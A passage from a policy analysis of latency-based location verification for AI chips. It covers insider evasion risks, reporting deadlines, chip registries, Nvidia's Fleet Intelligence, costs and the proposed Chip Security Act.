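The 200-kilometre figure assumes ordinary fibre. Radio links come closer to the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. At that speed, the same 10 milliseconds would allow a distance of 1,500 kilometres. A regulator who wants a limit that no network can beat should use the higher speed.

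### A data center in Johor Bahru

Suppose the records list a server in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, and the landmark is about 25 kilometres away in Singapore. The nearest Chinese city with more than two million people is Haikou, on the island of Hainan, roughly 2,200 kilometres from both. A reply from Haikou would take at least 22 milliseconds through fibre, or about 15 at the speed of light in a vacuum. A server in Johor Bahru might reply in 3 milliseconds, which would put it within 300 kilometres of Singapore, or 450 at the higher speed, and therefore outside China.

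A reply after 30 milliseconds is much harder to interpret. The chip could be up to 3,000 kilometres away, a range that includes Haikou and Shenzhen, but a server in Johor Bahru with a badly routed connection could be just as slow. The landmark in Singapore can therefore show that a chip is outside China, but not that it is inside. Investigators would need a fast reply to a landmark near the suspected Chinese city to prove that.

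*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how to combine delays from several landmarks to narrow down a chip's position, which is particularly useful near a border. The margin is smaller in Bangkok, for example, than in Johor Bahru. Kunming is less than 1,300 kilometres from Bangkok, so a Bangkok landmark must receive a reply within about 8 milliseconds to rule out Kunming at the higher signal speed.

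The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, estimates that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China. But central Singapore is less than 20 miles from Johor Bahru in Malaysia, so the check may not show which side of that border a chip is on. It also cannot distinguish a data center from a nearby warehouse, or detect remote access by a Chinese customer.

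### What an insider can influence

An insider at a server maker or data center cannot change signal speed and would need a chip's secret key to forge its signature. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case, for example, could not have produced a signed reply.

Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract the key. They propose identifying chips by their hardware characteristics, and in small tests their method recognised chips with up to 100 percent accuracy. Avellar and Grunewald note that a capable adversary could also interfere with the timing, especially one who controls a landmark.

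Most insiders would not need that kind of skill, because the check also relies on information that people supply.

| What the check relies on | Who usually supplies it | What an insider could do | Who could supply it instead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signal speed | Nobody; physics fixes it | Nothing | – |
| Secret key | Chip designer, during manufacture | Little, if the key is well protected | – |
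| Enrolment in the system | Data-center operator | Leave servers out | Chip designer and server maker, from their sales records |
| Declared location | Buyer, reseller or operator | Give a false site | A registry that checks the site with the landlord |
| Reason a chip is not reporting | Operator or the seller's service staff | Describe a missing server as stored or under repair | An inspector who has seen the server |
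| Timing result | Whoever runs the landmarks | Change or ignore a bad result | An operator with no stake in the sale |

If the chip reports, a false location is the easiest of these to expose, because the delay in the chip's response may not fit the claimed site. An unenrolled chip produces no result, so someone has to know it exists and notice that it is missing.

Who starts the check also matters. In Avellar and Grunewald's version, BIS periodically asks exporters or end users to have their chips contact the nearest landmark. A dishonest end user could reply that the servers are down for maintenance. If the system ran the checks automatically on a fixed schedule, the operator would have to explain every gap, and investigators could see how often it gave the same explanation.

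Avellar and Grunewald propose that chip manufacturers set up the landmarks. Manufacturers have the technical knowledge, but also a commercial reason to accept a weak explanation from a large customer. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, recommends that a third party certified by BIS run both the landmarks and the servers that collect the results, to avoid conflicts of interest.

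### Servers that never report

Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that a location check cannot detect diversion during shipping or storage. Most of the alleged diversion in the American cases took place at those stages.

If nobody switched on Company-1's servers in Southeast Asia before they allegedly went on to China, a landmark in Singapore would have had nothing to measure. Their new owners in China would have had good reason to keep them from contacting an American landmark. The timing check alone would probably have missed them.

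A reporting deadline could have caught them. If each server had been required to report within 60 days of delivery, those that allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 would have been overdue by mid-July at the latest. That was before Super Micro's auditors arrived in August and about five months before the Commerce Department's inspection. The August audit allegedly covered 2,107 units. At eight chips per unit, nearly 17,000 chips would have missed the deadline.

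Breakdowns could not explain a gap of that size, because at the 0.45 percent annual replacement rate observed in one large fleet, about 76 of those chips would need replacing in a year. Storage could explain it, and the dummy servers were allegedly meant to support that explanation. An insider at the server maker could have recorded that the customer's building was behind schedule and closed the query.

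The deadline is therefore useful only if someone not involved in the sale decides which excuses to accept. One workable rule would let a customer declare servers to be in storage only once, and for a limited time. After that, an inspector would choose a few at random and watch staff switch them on. The seller would ship nothing more to that customer until the inspector was satisfied.

This would also affect some honest customers. Data centers often open late, and a company waiting for its electricity connection could have hundreds of servers in boxes for months. It would have to pay for an inspection and wait for its next delivery. A longer deadline would spare more of these customers but give smugglers more time.

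Company-1's purchases show roughly how much time matters. It bought $2.4 billion worth of servers in the 18 months after June 2024, an average of $133 million a month. With a 60-day deadline and another month to investigate, Super Micro would have shipped about $400 million worth before it stopped. If Company-1 was diverting everything from the start, that is still a large loss, but the remaining $2 billion worth would not have shipped.

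The Florida and Houston cases show why the deadline should run from the first sale rather than from the export. The buyers were American companies, and in the Houston case the shipping papers described the chips as adapters. A system that began tracking chips when someone declared them for export would never have tracked these. Under a rule that covered domestic sales, the Houston firm would have had to say where its chips were and connect them.

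If Megaspeed's account is true, it might have benefited from such a system. A list showing that nearly all its chips had reported from Malaysia would have resolved most of the questions about its imports. If a third of them had never reported, investigators would have known which serial numbers to look for.

A stricter design could let chips run at full speed only after a recent successful check, so smugglers would gain little by keeping them offline. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* considers a similar design, in which chips determine their own location and restrict their operation in a forbidden area. But a required check would amount to a remote off switch, which many customers would find hard to accept, and a fault in the system could shut down a legitimate data center.

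### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's existing tool, Fleet Intelligence, started as maintenance software. In December 2025, Nvidia announced it as an optional service that customers would install themselves to monitor power use, temperature and faults. Nvidia also said that its chips had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. The service is now generally available and free.

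The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server, and it sends data to Nvidia's cloud service. The agent can read the machine's data but cannot change its settings, and its source code is public. According to Nvidia's technical introduction, the service also verifies chips' signatures daily or on demand. This check, called attestation, works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on Hopper, which includes the H100 and H200. It would therefore have excluded many of the servers in the Super Micro case and most of the chips in the Houston case. The older A100s that Janford Realtor allegedly sent to China are not on the service's list of supported chips.

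It is less clear how the tool determines location. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool uses data from the servers and communication delays. Nvidia's technical introduction does not describe a timing method, and it describes the tool as grouping machines by the place in which the customer enrolled them. If the customer enters the location, the chip's signature proves which chip replied but not where it was.

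According to NVIDIA's *User Interface Guide*, the dashboard shows only enrolled hardware. If a data center received 1,000 servers and enrolled 800, its managers could show an auditor 800 healthy servers, and the auditor would need the sales records to discover the other 200.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are companies that, like Megaspeed, specialise in renting out AI chips. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips. For comparison, *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Such estimates are very uncertain because they have to include undetected diversion.

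Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has not given a start date, listed the chips covered or explained what happens to companies that refuse. The requirement is still a real change, because a large group of customers can no longer decline. But it does not cover a company that buys chips as a front, such as Janford, because such a company is not a neocloud. And unless Nvidia compares enrolled chips with the server makers' delivery records, it will have trouble noticing when a neocloud enrols only some of its servers.

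### Cost

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts setup and maintenance at less than $1 million over several years, with several dozen landmarks. Avellar and Grunewald give a higher estimate of under $1 million for the chip software, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Both attribute their figures to Brass and Aarne. According to Transformer, the higher estimate assumes 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 each per year, so the estimates differ largely because of network size. An early demonstration on H100 chips used ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks, which suggests that some of the network could cost less.

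Even $12.5 million a year is small for this industry. Spread over a million chips, it comes to $12.50 per chip a year, while an eight-chip server in Megaspeed's records cost about $30,000 per chip.

CSET calls the cost of a full system "feasible but non-trivial". Its researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions, and Feldgoise told Tavenner that timing checks found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario. Of the five kinds of check the researchers reviewed, only these two met all four of their criteria of being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They want inspectors to follow up the leads that timing checks produce. BIS has few officers abroad, so those visits may be harder to arrange than the landmarks.

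### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster were among the sponsors of the House version. The original bill gave the government 180 days to introduce location checks. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text in March 2026 that gives the Commerce Secretary up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that are exported or change hands abroad (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

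Despite its name, the mechanism can be either electronic, such as timing checks, or physical, such as periodic on-site audits. The Commerce Department decides which to require. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that companies' own statements about their chips could also qualify. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced.

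Much of the bill's value against insiders therefore depends on what Commerce chooses. If it accepted scheduled audits or companies' statements, it would be relying on the same kinds of people whom insiders allegedly deceived or recruited in the Super Micro case. Requiring timing-based checks without a reporting deadline would miss servers that smugglers never connect. The flexibility is useful, though, because some secure data centers have no outside network connection and need another way to comply.

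The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. In November, Newsroom America listed it as one of three chip-security bills that senators might add to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. On 3 December, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had for the first time backed a group of bills on chip sales to China that members of his committee want in the defence bill. His endorsement probably covers this bill, but the report does not list the bills in the group.

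### Security, privacy and customer trust

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says that in private technical discussions, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on his account. Its decision to require Fleet Intelligence suggests that at least a basic version of the tracking is practical, but does not prove that the tool would withstand a determined smuggler.

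Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that the bill does not match the way companies build, deploy and move chips. The gap before first use supports part of that criticism and is a good reason to add a deadline and inspections, but it does little to justify abandoning checks on running chips.

Security is a more difficult objection. Chinese authorities have questioned whether Nvidia's chips contain hidden controls, and any software that communicates with the outside world gives attackers a possible target. Supporters reply that a timing check only requires the chip to sign a number, so it needs no backdoor or off switch. Engineers can also keep that function separate from the customer's work. Publishing the code, as Nvidia has done with its agent, lets customers see what data the software collects.

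The CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, says the software would not reveal which models customers are training or what data they use. It also argues that chip companies already collect more intrusive information, such as power use and temperature. These arguments are mostly convincing for the timing check, which reveals only an approximate region. A registry is more sensitive, because a list of every large group of AI chips and its declared address would interest foreign intelligence services. The registry's operator would have to limit access and log who looked up what.

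The CAIS Action Fund points out that the bill's option of on-site audits would protect data centers that are offline for security reasons. But a dishonest operator could also claim to need an offline site. Regulators could reduce this problem by approving such sites before delivery and inspecting them more often.

Foreign customers may distrust tracked American chips and buy from Huawei or another Chinese company instead. Transformer noted in 2025 that those competitors were still far behind in quality and scale, which limited how many customers could leave. Customers may also resent rules that apply only to foreigners, as Nvidia's new requirement does. Applying the same check to American data centers would address that complaint and help with front buyers inside the United States, though American companies would probably object.

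### What a registry, enrolment and independent landmarks would add

BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export, as Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. A registry would give BIS a list to start from. The chip designer could enter each chip's serial number and public key, the server maker could record which server contains the chip, and the buyer could confirm delivery and the address. An insider at the server maker could then no longer leave servers out of the registry unnoticed.

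Resales are the weak point, because a small reseller may not report them. CSET recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several changes of owner. That body could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party. The registry could also list the last known owner as responsible for a chip until a new owner confirms receipt, which would give an honest reseller a strong reason to report the sale.

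Mandatory enrolment would stop data centers from choosing which chips to include. With a reporting deadline as well, a missing chip would be noticed even if everyone at the site said nothing was wrong. With independent landmarks, companies that profit from the sale would not control the measurement. An insider could still invent a reason for a missing server, but would have to convince an investigator who already knew its serial number and when it should have reported.

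None of this would stop the first truckload from leaving a warehouse. The registry's operator could also have a dishonest employee, so the registry would need a permanent record of changes and a second person to approve any change of location.

BIS may be able to start before Congress acts. It can attach conditions to the licences that its November 2026 rule requires for Malaysia and four other countries. It could require new Blackwell servers in those countries to report their location within a fixed period, and could refuse further licences to customers whose servers do not. BIS would need a separate rule to cover sales under the exemption for American-owned companies.
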